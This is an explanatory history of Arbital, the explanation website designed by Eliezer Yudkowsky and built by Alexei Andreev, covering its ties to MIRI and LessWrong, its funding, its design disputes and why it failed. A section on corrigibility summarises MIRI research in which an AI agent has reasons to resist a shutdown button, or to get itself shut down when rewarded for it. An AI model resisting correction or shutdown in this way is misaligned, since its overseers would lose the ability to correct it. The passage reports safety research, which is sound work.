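# Arbital's ties to MIRI and the LessWrong community

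## Arbital, MIRI and LessWrong: who ran what

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult ideas, and its makers also planned for it to host arguments about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, came up with the idea, and a small for-profit company built the site between 2015 and 2017. It never attracted a large audience. It left behind a guide to Bayes' rule (the rule of probability that governs how far new evidence should change a belief), some other pages of mathematics, and a long set of articles on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for the site, mostly on subjects related to alignment. That estimate comes from *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), which announced that the online forum LessWrong had taken over Arbital's public pages.

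Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, in 2009, as a place to discuss reasoning and AI. While he was designing Arbital, he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI alignment. The three are hard to tell apart mainly because he was involved in all of them from the start.

### MIRI and LessWrong before Arbital

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest of the three, in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2013 it took its present name, cut back its public outreach and turned to mathematical research on how to make such a system safe. By the time Arbital was running, MIRI described itself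 as a research nonprofit that worked on "key technical questions" about smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2016).

Yudkowsky did not manage MIRI in this period. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director until mid-2015, when Nate Soares, who had come from Google the year before, took over. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) gives Yudkowsky's title as senior researcher.

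MIRI was funded by donations and grants. The investor Peter Thiel was an important donor from about 2006 until 2015. From 2016 to 2020 MIRI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It gave $500,000 in August 2016, despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed, and $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. On 23 December 2016, Bensinger (2016) told supporters in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* that MIRI was halfway to the $160,000 it needed to cover a shortfall. Open Philanthropy's total had passed $14.7 million by July 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. MIRI has since gone back to addressing the public. MIRI (2025) told donors that its communications team's main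 recent work was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson had started. In February 2009 he used his posts there to seed LessWrong, a new site where anyone could write. MIRI listed LessWrong among its accomplishments for 2009 and called it a key venue for recruitment, since many of the people in its visiting fellows programme had first heard of MIRI there. The readers and blogs that gathered around LessWrong came to be known as the rationalist community.

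LessWrong was in decline when Arbital began. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, moved most of his work to his blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong. One commenter said in 2018 that nobody had maintained the site. In 2016 Anna Salamon, a user named Vaniver and some others began the effort that Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* lists as the "LessWrong revival". The site relaunched in late 2017 as LessWrong 2.0, with a full-time team and new software.

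In 2015 MIRI had a research staff and donors, and LessWrong had a large archive and a shrinking readership. Arbital began as a separate startup.

### What Arbital was meant to do

Most of what is known about the company comes from Alexei Andreev, the programmer who founded it. He wrote his history of it, *Arbital postmortem* (2018), from memory and warns that his dates are fuzzy. But Yudkowsky and the other two members of the core team reviewed the text before he published it, so it is a better source than one man's recollection alone.

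Yudkowsky brought Andreev the idea in the summer of 2014. Andreev understood it as some kind of software for mapping knowledge, looked into earlier attempts, found what he calls a "huge graveyard" of them and said no. (Yudkowsky's first name for the project was Zanaduu, a joke on Xanadu, a hypertext system famous for decades of unfinished work.) In January 2015, after failing to find a startup idea of his own, Andreev changed his mind. He reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good record with projects, and that at worst the tool would be useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky supplied the design and Andreev wrote the code.

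Andreev did not grasp the whole plan until that summer. It was to solve five problems: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma. The two of them meant to take these roughly in order, with some work in parallel.

Arbital focused on explanations first because Yudkowsky thought the web was bad at them. In *Arbital: Solving online explanations*, a post on the company's blog, he wrote that Wikipedia is much better for looking up the population of Melbourne than for understanding Bayes' rule. An explanation that suits a programmer will confuse a high-school student who is good at maths, and one written for the student will bore a mathematician. Wikipedia cannot add a page for each of them, because people find its articles by searching for the obvious name, and many variants would make the site hard to navigate. On Arbital, each page was to explain a single concept. Authors could add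 alternative versions for different readers, called lenses, which appeared as tabs. They could also mark which concepts a page taught and which it assumed. The software would use those marks to build a reading path for each person, leaving out what they already knew.

Arbital's larger ambition was debate. An argument, like a concept, might have one page that everybody used, with its branches laid out and some indication of who believed what. Yudkowsky hoped people would then "just check Arbital" for the state of a controversy, much as they check Wikipedia for a fact. He said this was considerably harder than explaining things and needed solutions that Arbital did not yet have. Andreev, writing as alexei, acknowledged in *Arbital: fixing online discussion* that at the end of January 2016 the site had a basic comment system but none of the other features planned for discussion.

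The remaining three problems were notifications, rating and karma. Notifications would tell readers about new replies and articles, and tell writers when somebody had commented or proposed an edit. Rating meant identifying good pages and comments in a way that people could not game. Andreev thought a proper solution might replace Yelp, the review site for restaurants and shops. Karma meant scoring users, deciding what a high score would allow them to do, and working out whether a reputation in mathematics should count in a discussion of art.

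Later in 2015, Yudkowsky set out the design in a 55-page document. One of the builders afterwards guessed that the team had implemented about 15% of it. The team made a serious attempt at the first two problems and got no further.

Arbital's motive was close to MIRI's even when its pages covered mathematical topics such as logarithms. Andreev says the founders mainly wanted to explain AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, but held back because a site with only AI safety on it, most of it by Yudkowsky, would never win general use or trust. Mathematics became Arbital's public focus instead. *Arbital* (Andreev 2015), the site's description of itself as revised in August 2016, promises "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations", with physics, economics, health and even e-sports to follow, and does not mention AI. Yet when a reader asked Andreev in 2017 what his next version had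 in common with the old one, he answered that he was building it because it would help with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

### Who paid for Arbital

Andreev wanted a for-profit consumer startup and financed it as one. Yudkowsky's blog post ends by asking for money from accredited investors, people US law considers rich enough to risk backing a young company. The post is undated, but Yudkowsky says in it that he and Andreev have been working for about a year and that one programmer cannot finish the job. This suggests he wrote it in early 2016, before anyone else had joined.

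In August 2016 the company raised about $300,000 from about nine investors. Most invested because of Yudkowsky, and a few knew Andreev personally. In December, alexei and Eric B described the backers in *Arbital as single conversational locus* as individual "rationalist / EA [effective altruist] angel investors" and estimated that the money would last at least a year. They planned to make money the way consumer startups usually do, by making something valuable, attracting a great many users, and then finding a way to charge. Andreev later conceded that the path from what they were building to income had been too indirect.

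Open Philanthropy made its $500,000 grant to MIRI in the same month, August 2016. The grant and the investment in Arbital came from overlapping groups of people, but the grant was a gift to a charity, while Arbital's nine investors could hope for a return. Neither Andreev nor his colleagues name MIRI among the investors. According to Timelines, MIRI did pay Yudkowsky in 2016 to write about alignment for Arbital, although the entry has a note that further details may not exist. That would be payment for writing, and it gave MIRI no stake in the company.

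### Dates

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | Yudkowsky pitches the idea to Andreev, who declines | Andreev |
| January 2015 | Andreev reconsiders, and the two start work | Andreev |
| End of 2015 | The company opens a private test version for MIRI | Andreev |
| Around April 2016 | Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar join; the main subject becomes mathematics | Andreev |
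| August 2016 | About nine investors put in some $300,000 | Andreev |
| December 2016 | The team, now working on discussion, offers Arbital as a successor to LessWrong | alexei and Eric B |
| Early 2017 | The team splits: Rogstad and Zolayvar leave, and Andreev goes on alone with a blogging platform, Arbital 2.0 | Andreev |
| Late 2017 | LessWrong reopens as LessWrong 2.0 | EA Forum |
| 30 January 2018 | Andreev publishes the postmortem | Andreev |
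| February 2025 | LessWrong announces the import of Arbital's public pages | *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* |

The LessWrong team dates the end of the project to 2017, which is right for the software. The original team broke up early that year, and by December Andreev had accepted that Arbital 2.0 did not have the momentum to succeed. At the end of January 2018 he was still shutting down the company and arranging for its software and intellectual property to go to MIRI. Yudkowsky was still publishing alignment articles on the website after the split, and arbital.com stayed online for years afterwards, though it loaded slowly and, towards the end, users could not log in.

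### The people in more than one place

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a researcher there, also founded LessWrong and came up with Arbital's design, although his official position at the company was only adviser.

Soares ran MIRI from June 2015 and also wrote for Arbital. His guide to logarithms was one of the two long pieces the team used to show what the site could do. A former Arbital employee recalled that Soares had strong opinions about what Yudkowsky wanted the product to be, and was as busy as Yudkowsky.

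Anna Salamon connected Arbital with LessWrong. She was the company's other named adviser while she was helping to start the forum's revival. alexei and Eric B credit her with a large part in Arbital's move from explanations towards the kind of discussion that LessWrong used to host. When the team could not agree on a direction in early 2017, she helped to mediate.

Oliver Habryka came to Arbital around that time, while Andreev was on a break to recover from burnout. He went on to LessWrong 2.0, and in October 2018 he announced the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers that the LessWrong team built with MIRI's help. He is the clearest example of someone who brought experience from Arbital directly to the rebuilt forum.

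People whose job was Arbital did most of the daily work. Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar were its three full-time engineers, and Eric Bruylant, who had experience with the Wikipedia community, looked after the volunteer writers part time.

Because so many of the same people were involved, outsiders could not easily tell whose project Arbital was. When Andreev reported in *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) that the first version had not worked, a LessWrong reader wondered how much to count the failure against "other activities of MIRI". One commenter replied that they were unsure whether Arbital had been a MIRI activity at all, and another said it had very little to do with MIRI beyond being Yudkowsky's idea.

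Arbital was legally separate from MIRI. It was a for-profit company with its own founder and investors, and it owned the software, so Andreev had to arrange a transfer to MIRI when he closed the company. He had said in 2017 that MIRI would probably adopt the site if the venture failed completely. Arbital also had no authority over LessWrong. In December 2016 the company's team guessed that Arbital would one day officially replace the forum, but added in a footnote that LessWrong's administrators would decide when and how.

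## What MIRI's published plans say about Yudkowsky's time and the alignment articles

MIRI published yearly reviews and plans telling its supporters what its staff had done and what they meant to do next. Four of these documents cover 2015 to 2017. From 2016 onwards, they include writing about alignment as part of Yudkowsky's job, but none of the four mentions Arbital by name or gives a figure for his hours.

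### The review of 2015

Malo Bourgon (2016), who had recently become MIRI's chief operating officer, reviewed 2015 the following summer. Besides covering research, hiring and workshops, he counted 20 new "strategic and expository pieces", including 11 strategic analyses, two interviews and a new list of frequently asked questions. He also counted the 31 articles and 27 blog posts on AI Impacts, a forecasting project that Katja Grace ran independently with MIRI's support.

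Yudkowsky appears as a researcher and an author. He had worked with Benya Fallenstein and Soares on functional decision theory, MIRI's favoured account of rational choice. He had written for Edge.org, a website of essays by scientists and other intellectuals. MIRI had also published *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a book of his old blog posts, just before he finished his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

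Bourgon left out Arbital, although Yudkowsky had spent part of the year designing it. This may be partly because MIRI's staff only got a test version at the end of 2015. Arbital also belonged to a separate company. AI Impacts was independent too, but MIRI handled donations for it ($80,480 that year) and so had a reason to report on what it produced.

MIRI counted Yudkowsky as a full member of its research team throughout. At the start of 2015 the team consisted of him, Fallenstein and Soares. Soares then moved into management and four people joined. Bourgon put the new total at six, which must include Yudkowsky. MIRI's October 2016 fundraising appeal reported six research fellows and one assistant (MIRI 2016). Soares, who wrote the appeal, left himself out of the count because his main role was administrative, but he included Yudkowsky, who by then was spending part of his time on exposition.

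### The plan to split his time

Soares had announced that arrangement two months earlier, in the August strategy update from MIRI (2016). He wrote that he and Yudkowsky would be "splitting our time" between MIRI's open research problems and expository writing. Yudkowsky was writing about alignment theory, and Soares would write about forecasting and MIRI's strategy.

Soares put this under the first of MIRI's three priorities, technical progress, rather than the third, communication with other researchers. Just before it, he listed who would work on each research area. Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant and four others had logical uncertainty, decision theory and a related problem. Jessica Taylor and four others had the new machine learning research programme. Yudkowsky is in neither group. Soares said Yudkowsky would continue working on the research problems, but he was the only team member not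 listed under a particular one.

Soares expected Taylor's programme to take up about half of MIRI's research effort, but he gave no proportions for Yudkowsky's time. "Splitting" could mean half and half or one day a week.

Soares also did not say where Yudkowsky's writing would appear. Some of Yudkowsky's explanatory work was unrelated to Arbital. In May 2016 he gave a talk at Stanford on why alignment is difficult, and in October a shorter version at New York University. He was also corresponding with the author and podcaster Sam Harris about a possible book or recorded dialogue.

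The clearest link between the plan and the website comes from a LessWrong discussion in March 2017, under the post *What's up with Arbital?* A reader asked how Yudkowsky's work on Arbital related to MIRI, given how little of his MIRI work was publicly visible. Someone replied by pointing to the "Going Forward" part of MIRI's latest annual review, which repeats Soares's sentences about expository writing, and added that explaining AI safety was very important and that Yudkowsky was particularly well suited to it. They evidently took the Arbital articles to be the writing MIRI had planned. That is reasonable and fits the report that MIRI paid Yudkowsky to write for Arbital in 2016, but it comes from a forum comment, not from MIRI.

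### Looking for hours

The best chance to get a figure for Yudkowsky's time came in October 2016, when MIRI (2016) took public questions on the EA Forum. Asked how many hours full-time staff worked, MIRI said the average was between 40 and 50 a week, depending on the month, and that some people worked 60 to 100 at busy times.

MIRI's staff also kept rough records of how they spent their time. MIRI may well have had a figure for Yudkowsky's expository writing, then, but it gave only the overall average in its answer. It also warned against taking the records too seriously, especially for researchers, who do not log the time they spend thinking away from their desks. Garrabrant, for example, came up with logical induction, MIRI's biggest result of the year, on his walk to work.

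If Yudkowsky had worked an average week and split it evenly, he would have spent 20 to 25 hours of it on exposition, but there is no evidence that he did either.

Another questioner asked how MIRI balanced research and outreach. The answer, which its writer described as eyeballing, was about six hours of research for every hour of outreach across the organization. Outreach mostly meant talking to AI groups and preparing for joint research. It is unclear which category a long article on alignment theory would fall under, and since Soares had listed Yudkowsky's writing under research, the ratio doesn't help work out Yudkowsky's share.

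Asked for MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, Soares answered that it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. His examples were the machine-learning research agenda and the paper on logical induction. He thought both were important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and written it faster. He did not mention Yudkowsky's articles in that answer. Elsewhere in the session he called technical writing talent one of MIRI's key bottlenecks and asked good writers to get in touch. Soon afterward, MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Matthew Graves had joined as a staff writer.

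### A long edit, and research in private

In a March 2017 review of the previous year, Bourgon named the writing by Yudkowsky and Soares "AGI alignment overviews" (MIRI, 2017). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the wide range of problems people can.) A large amount of content was ready, and editing was beginning, which Bourgon expected to take rather long.

He also reported that, of MIRI's seven outstanding goals, the fifth had become somewhat more important and the last two less important. Going by the order of his list, the fifth is the alignment overviews, and the last two are academic events and paper-writing. MIRI had accepted Soares's complaint about write-ups and planned to spend less time on papers.

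The content awaiting an edit may not have been the articles on Arbital. The overviews included Soares's pieces on strategy, and Yudkowsky's Arbital pages were already public. Bourgon's description could fit either a plan to turn those pages into something more polished or separate drafts that nobody outside MIRI had seen.

In April, MIRI published its plan for the coming year, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Research on the alignment problem remained the first priority, but much of it would now be private. Senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. They wanted to explore new directions that might also help people build AGI, and they planned to keep that work private until at least late 2017 because publishing it might leave less time to solve alignment. Keeping it private would also spare the researchers from having to weigh the danger of each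 new result.

MIRI still planned to provide accessible overviews of some research areas and a more systematic account of its strategic views, including why it considered alignment difficult and how one might limit the scope of an AI system's work. The plan does not specify who would write these, and it does not mention Yudkowsky. Soares had handed much of his management and communications work to colleagues so that he could do more research.

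As MIRI kept more of its research private, it became harder for outsiders to judge how Yudkowsky spent his time. Someone who saw only his public Arbital articles might conclude that he had started writing explanations full-time, and would have no way to check.

### What he wrote

The articles are better evidence of Yudkowsky's effort than the plans. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* gives a total of a quarter of a million words, including his pages on mathematics. That is as long as two or three ordinary books, and would take about a year to write at a thousand finished words every working day. Yudkowsky's actual pace is unknown, but this was a large piece of work for someone who also had a research job.

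Arbital's *By Likes* list, which gives each page's authors and a line or two about it, is a good guide to the site's subjects. Many of the pages name a way for a plan to go wrong. "Edge instantiation" is when an AI asked to make people happy fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. "Nearest unblocked strategy" is about what to expect if you patch an AI's preferences to rule out one bad solution. "Mindcrime" is the possibility that a machine intelligence contains vast numbers of unhappy conscious processes.

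Other pages cover problems in designing an AI's goals. The "ontology identification problem" is the problem of connecting those goals to the AI's model of the world when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like. A related page, "Rescuing the utility function", describes an agent that values heat and then discovers that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. Yudkowsky advises that the agent switch to valuing the disordered motion that heat turns out to be.

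Some of this was plainly MIRI's subject matter. "Vingean reflection", the problem of reasoning about a future self that is smarter than you, is both an Arbital page and a standard heading in MIRI's research reports. "Diamond maximizer" is about how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Soares used the same example to explain how MIRI chose its research problems. He described the method, posting as So8res, in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a page of his EA Forum posts. You pretend the problem is much easier, for example that you have vast computing power and want only diamond, rather than anything as hard to describe as human values. Then you look for the parts you still don't know how to solve and work on those first.

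MIRI's staff also used Arbital as a reference at least once. In the October 2016 session, someone asked about the status of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The answer cited Arbital's page on it, where Yudkowsky says the idea is too complicated for anyone's first attempt at an AI. Arbital's account was more current than the original paper, which was 11 years old when So8res called it fairly out of date, and he did not necessarily endorse its details.

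Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher outside MIRI who had moved to OpenAI by October 2016, also used Arbital to post essays on AI control. He and Soares disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled theory of how it reasons, a question close to the centre of MIRI's case for its research. Yudkowsky published his dialogue about rockets on both Arbital and MIRI's blog. It imagines people talking about space travel the way they talk about AI, and it is near the top of Arbital's list of liked pages.

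### Corrigibility in a report, on a forum and on Arbital

Corrigibility shows how Arbital fitted in with the other places where MIRI published. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people who built it, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. In the question session, MIRI's staff explained why they could not just leave this to training. A system that had fully learned what people want would let them correct it, but the difficulty is getting it to do so before it has finished learning, when it most needs correction.

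MIRI set out the problem in a 2014 technical report, *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, who presented it at an academic AI workshop the following January. *Corrigibility* examines a deliberately small case, an agent with a button that is supposed to shut it down. An agent with a goal has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for shutting down, they may reward it too much and give it a reason to get the button pressed.

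One proposal was to adjust the rewards so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then has no motive to interfere with the button, but it also has no motive to keep the button working or to build the same behaviour into any new system it creates. None of the proposals in the report met every requirement. So8res later described the report's models as very limited toys that captured only a small part of the problem.

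MIRI launched the Agent Foundations Forum in 2015 as a public site where alignment researchers could discuss the technical work that came next. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts there that year. These were often partial results, which specialists could build on long before there was a paper. The forum had a digest of work on "error tolerance", MIRI's heading for corrigibility and other ways to reduce the danger from an AI that its designers got partly wrong.

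Bourgon wrote that in 2015 MIRI had fixed some minor defects in its understanding of corrigibility but had made no big breakthrough. He thought the problem might be less tractable than MIRI had supposed, or might have to wait for progress elsewhere. The following year, MIRI had to drop a corrigibility project with Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley. It had won a $75,000 grant for the project but could not fill the research post in time.

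On Arbital, Yudkowsky could write about the part of corrigibility that nobody knew how to express mathematically. In "Hard problem of corrigibility", he asks for an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it: unfinished, possibly mistaken in ways it cannot detect, and dangerous if it does anything drastic without asking first. This is a much stronger requirement than leaving a shutdown button alone. He suggests that this attitude may have a fairly simple core, which would be the same if aliens were building the AI. If so, programmers could give a machine this attitude without first spelling out everything that humans value.

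This describes what a solution would have to be like but gives no algorithm. It suited Arbital's format of one concept per page, but would have been an odd workshop submission. For corrigibility, at least, Arbital became the main place for the informal idea, while the formal models stayed in papers and on the forum.

MIRI publicized the forum more than it did Arbital. In its September 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed new forum posts and new articles at AI Impacts but included no item about Arbital. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev regrets not pushing to move the forum onto Arbital once the first usable version was ready. The forum's members were already writing about alignment and would have been easy to reach. They stayed on the forum, and it took many months for anyone at MIRI besides Yudkowsky to start using Arbital.

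## What Arbital's builders and users reported

Andreev wrote about Arbital twice on LessWrong, and readers questioned him under both posts. He published *What's up with Arbital?* in spring 2017, soon after the team split. The events were recent, but he was starting a second platform and looking for bloggers to interview about it, and he kept the bad news short. He published *Arbital postmortem* about ten months later, when he was closing the company and had little left to promote. Yudkowsky and two other colleagues reviewed it. All three had disagreed with him about how to run Arbital, so they would probably have caught a false statement about who did what. He says at the top that the judgements are his own, and his figures for readers and writers are from memory.

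The comments come from a wider range of people. Some had worked on Arbital or had turned down an invitation to write for it, and others had never figured out what the site was for. In a few cases, the commenter's identity is inferred from context.

### An adviser who directed the product

Yudkowsky was officially only an adviser. Under the postmortem, a reader named Said Achmiz asked whether advisers commonly had such far-reaching control over what a founder does, and Andreev replied that they did not.

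For about a year and a half, Yudkowsky decided what Arbital would be. Even after Rogstad and Zolayvar joined, the three engineers still had Yudkowsky "dictate features and their design". When they tried to do something their own way, he frequently overruled them, though Andreev says he always had a decent reason. They could not predict what he would want next, and because he was not in the office every day, they often had to stop and wait for him.

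The two founders disagreed from the start about when to seek feedback from users. Andreev wanted to build something small, show it to people and learn from their reactions. Yudkowsky thought people could not give useful feedback on a product they had not yet used, and said he could bring in users himself once it was ready. Yudkowsky later wrote a dialogue about this kind of dispute, and Andreev says "Startup Founder 1" in it is him. When Andreev showed people an early version around April 2015, they were lukewarm. He could not tell whether they disliked the idea or had not understood it, because there was little to look at and he had to explain the rest aloud. He now thinks he should have spent a month or two drawing detailed screens and showing them to people, including Yudkowsky.

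The engineers still depended on Yudkowsky after he wrote a 55-page design. Andreev estimated that an unambiguous specification of just the parts they did build would run to about 200 pages. Habryka, who never spoke to Yudkowsky directly while working at Arbital, thought the written material was not enough to reconstruct what Yudkowsky had in mind. Habryka said that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people would quickly propose things he considered very bad ideas. Achmiz suggested that Yudkowsky could type up the rest, or explain it to someone and record it. Andreev, writing as alexei in *All of alexei's Comments + Replies*, replied that Achmiz was underestimating how specific every detail had to be before Yudkowsky would approve it. The team had looked for someone who thought like Yudkowsky and could work on Arbital full time, but found no one.

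Another commenter was less patient, and wrote that "a 55 page spec should not leave people basically in the dark".

The drawbacks were clearest in the system of requisites, the marks Arbital used to build reading paths. The engineers kept reworking it, partly because Yudkowsky was never satisfied, and ended up trying to make about 30 pages fit together exactly right. Andreev thinks they should have accepted it as good enough. He often joked that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. He also says that some features solved a problem only Yudkowsky had, and that even Yudkowsky didn't use others.

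Around August 2016 the three engineers took over the decisions and consulted Yudkowsky only occasionally. Waiting for him had been a real problem, but Andreev says their pace "really slowed down" after the change, because nobody was in sole charge of the product and they argued over minute details. He still admired the design in 2018, when he wrote that he would be hard pressed to find a better website for writing explanations.

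### MIRI's staff as test users

Andreev spent about a month improving the site's look and layout before MIRI's staff got their private test version at the end of 2015. A designer, Greg Schwartz, helped him simplify the screens and often urged him to drop features. Andreev looked forward to having users besides Yudkowsky, but MIRI's staff were slow to start using the site. Around August 2016, according to *Arbital postmortem*, Yudkowsky was still the only person seriously using the product.

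Andreev does not say why MIRI's researchers held back from using Arbital. They already had the Agent Foundations Forum for technical discussion, and few of them had reason to write the kind of page Arbital was best at. Andreev had built the site around Yudkowsky, but he came to think that only a few people in the world write explanations as long and complex as Yudkowsky's, and that the nearest group was probably college textbook authors.

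In 2017 a reader asked Andreev why Arbital combined an encyclopedia, a debate system and a blog. Andreev replied that Yudkowsky had wanted all of them and was using basically all of them. He later complained about features nobody used. The two statements are slightly in tension, but both can be true because the 2017 answer was about the site's main functions and the complaint was about particular features.

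### Was Arbital a MIRI project?

Two replies on LessWrong in 2017 addressed Arbital's ties to MIRI. One said that Arbital had very little to do with MIRI and that the project, unlike AI, was outside Yudkowsky's expertise. The other pointed to MIRI's plans for expository writing. Andreev may have written both, since he had offered to take questions, but neither is confirmed as his.

The two answers address different questions, though they look contradictory. A reader called Viliam asked whether a failed startup reflected on MIRI's competence, and another reader asked what Yudkowsky's writing was for. MIRI could have wanted the articles without running the company that hosted them.

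Andreev's history supports that reading. In it, MIRI is the first test audience and the organisation that would receive the software at the end. Andreev never describes MIRI approving a budget or a feature, and he attributes the changes of direction to Arbital's own team. One commenter, who admitted not knowing the legal position, thought Yudkowsky could in practice have ended the project and returned the investors' money. Even if that is right, the power was Yudkowsky's rather than MIRI's. On this evidence, Arbital was not a MIRI project, although the alignment articles were probably part of Yudkowsky's work for MIRI.

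The two organisations shared a purpose, and Andreev wrote about it in 2018. He thought a site about AI safety would no longer lack credibility, because both the field and MIRI's research had become more widely accepted. He said that if he worked in the area again, he would go back to making an explanation website for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety.

### A dozen writers

During the mathematics phase, the team invited people to contribute, held a writing party and ran a Slack channel, where Bruylant built a small community. Arbital announced in an update that anyone could write a page and submit it to the mathematics section. At its height, the site had about a dozen regulars who wrote a few pages every week, mostly for themselves and their friends. Andreev thought some of the pages were pretty good, but there were too few writers and he did not know how to find more.

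Andreev remembers between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most were redirected from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem, so even this small audience was largely one he already had. The new Bayes guide was popular, but Andreev could not tell whether readers liked it because of Arbital's format or because Yudkowsky had written it.

The most useful account of why writers didn't contribute comes from Qiaochu Yuan. When the team approached him in 2016, he said he would think about it, and he then made only a handful of small edits. In a comment on the postmortem, he wrote that he found answering questions on Math StackExchange almost too addictive. He doesn't have to choose a topic there, he can see what the questioner is confused about, and the person thanks him for his answer. Writing for Arbital seemed to him more like writing for Wikipedia, where he wouldn't know whom he was helping and would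 get little credit.

Yuan also disliked the idea of dividing an explanation among several authors. If he wrote only a few pages of a sequence, readers' understanding of them would depend on other people's pages, which he had not checked. Writing the whole sequence would mean keeping all the earlier pages in mind while imagining a reader he had never met. He would have found it easier to explain logarithms to several people, one at a time. Andreev replied that this made it even clearer to him that collaborative explanations could not easily work.

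### The turn to debate

In November 2016 Anna Salamon published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* on LessWrong. She argued that people who wanted to make progress on AI safety and the wider problems around it needed one continuing conversation, in which they replied to each other, built on arguments they had already accepted, and had to respond when someone pointed out a mistake. This required a common set of posts that everyone could be expected to have read. LessWrong used to provide one, she wrote, but good writing was now appearing on scattered sites, and nobody could count on others having seen it.

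A member of the Arbital team replied under the post that the company had moved from mathematics to discussion about two weeks earlier. The decision therefore probably came before the post, but Salamon may still have influenced it, since she was already advising the company. Andreev recalls that the team struggled for about a month before accepting that the mathematics plan was failing and settling on a new one.

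The new design was based on claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Readers voted on a claim by giving a probability or by marking how far they agreed. The team hoped people would blog on Arbital and make a claim for each important point they discussed. Other bloggers discussing the same point could reuse the claim, so the votes and discussion would collect in one place and readers could see where people disagreed. Andreev's favourite example was a page of predictions from Slate Star Codex. The team had rejected the more obvious design, a tree of arguments and counterarguments, because trees are hard to read and maintain. In 2017 Andreev called claims "moderately successful".

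When Arbital announced its discussion platform, it said it would grow by invitation until it had a good way to promote the best material. It wanted to avoid an "Eternal September", internet slang for what happens when newcomers arrive faster than a community can teach them its norms.

It is unclear how seriously the team meant to replace LessWrong. In the announcement, the team wrote that replacing it "is not an explicit goal", but offered to import LessWrong's archives if its users decided to move together. In 2018 Andreev recalled that becoming LessWrong's successor "wasn't exactly our intention at the time". He was probably remembering the announcement's cautious wording. alexei and Eric B had also told LessWrong's readers that they guessed Arbital would one day replace the forum. That guess is better evidence of what Andreev was hoping for, though it was also part of an appeal for participants.

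One commenter on Salamon's post thought it was a really bad idea for Andreev to hint that Arbital was working on something. The commenter believed that people were finally ready to do something about LessWrong, and that vague promises of a future alternative might divide them and leave everything as it was. Bloggers the team approached gave what Andreev calls "some mild support".

Andreev had expected more help from the rationalist community, which had few big projects, and was upset not to get it. During his break in early 2017 he concluded that most rationalists, himself included, would not put serious work into improving online debate, however much they liked the idea. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to carry on with the existing plan, but Andreev no longer thought it could work, and the team broke up. The later activity on LessWrong 2.0 pleasantly surprised him, and he counted it as some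 evidence against his conclusion about rationalists.

### Why did it fail?

Andreev explains both phases in much the same way. People told him they would love a site with intuitive explanations or well-organised debates, but it took him a while to realise that they imagined somebody else doing the writing. Almost nobody would write the content, even among people who could.

Many readers instead blamed the site, which was very slow. One described a blank page for about ten seconds, then a browser that froze for perhaps another ten before any text appeared. Andreev acknowledged that pages could take up to 30 seconds to load. Readers also thought Arbital was closed to them. One asked how to contribute and was told there was a waiting list, and another tried to open an account and failed. By default, visitors could only propose a comment, which the page's owner then had to approve. One reader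 responded on Facebook to something Rogstad had written on Arbital, because Facebook had a box to type in.

Arbital was also hard to discover from LessWrong. One commenter searched Google for links from the forum to Arbital and found none outside LessWrong's wiki. The search missed at least one link, to "Rescuing the utility function", in a post by another commenter. That commenter had found Yudkowsky's articles only by accident, through a mention on the Agent Foundations Forum.

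Andreev accepted part of this. He said the team had restricted comments out of a premature worry about trolls and had probably made a mistake about openness, although he was not sure when. But he pointed out that they had approached many people about the mathematics version, just not through LessWrong, and that Yudkowsky had promoted it on Facebook. For the debate phase, they had approached people who were excited about the platform and already blogged a lot. He argued that if those people contributed little, less enthusiastic ones would have contributed even less.

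Andreev was not a natural recruiter. When a reader said in 2017 that they could be persuaded to write about set theory, someone, evidently Andreev, replied "I'm not into persuading people" and invited them to go ahead. In the postmortem he says that the team badly needed someone to find users and talk to them all the time, and that no one on the team had the experience or the inclination.

Yudkowsky's explanation appears in two short replies under the postmortem. They are almost certainly his, since the writer speaks as the designer and other commenters treat the replies as Yudkowsky's. He said his design would have given people incentives to write, but the project ran out of time before the team implemented those features. He also said he had never predicted that any version they did build would attract lots of users, and had told the team so. Some readers were sceptical, finding it odd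 to leave the features meant to attract writers until years into the project if writers were essential. Rating and karma came last in the original plan.

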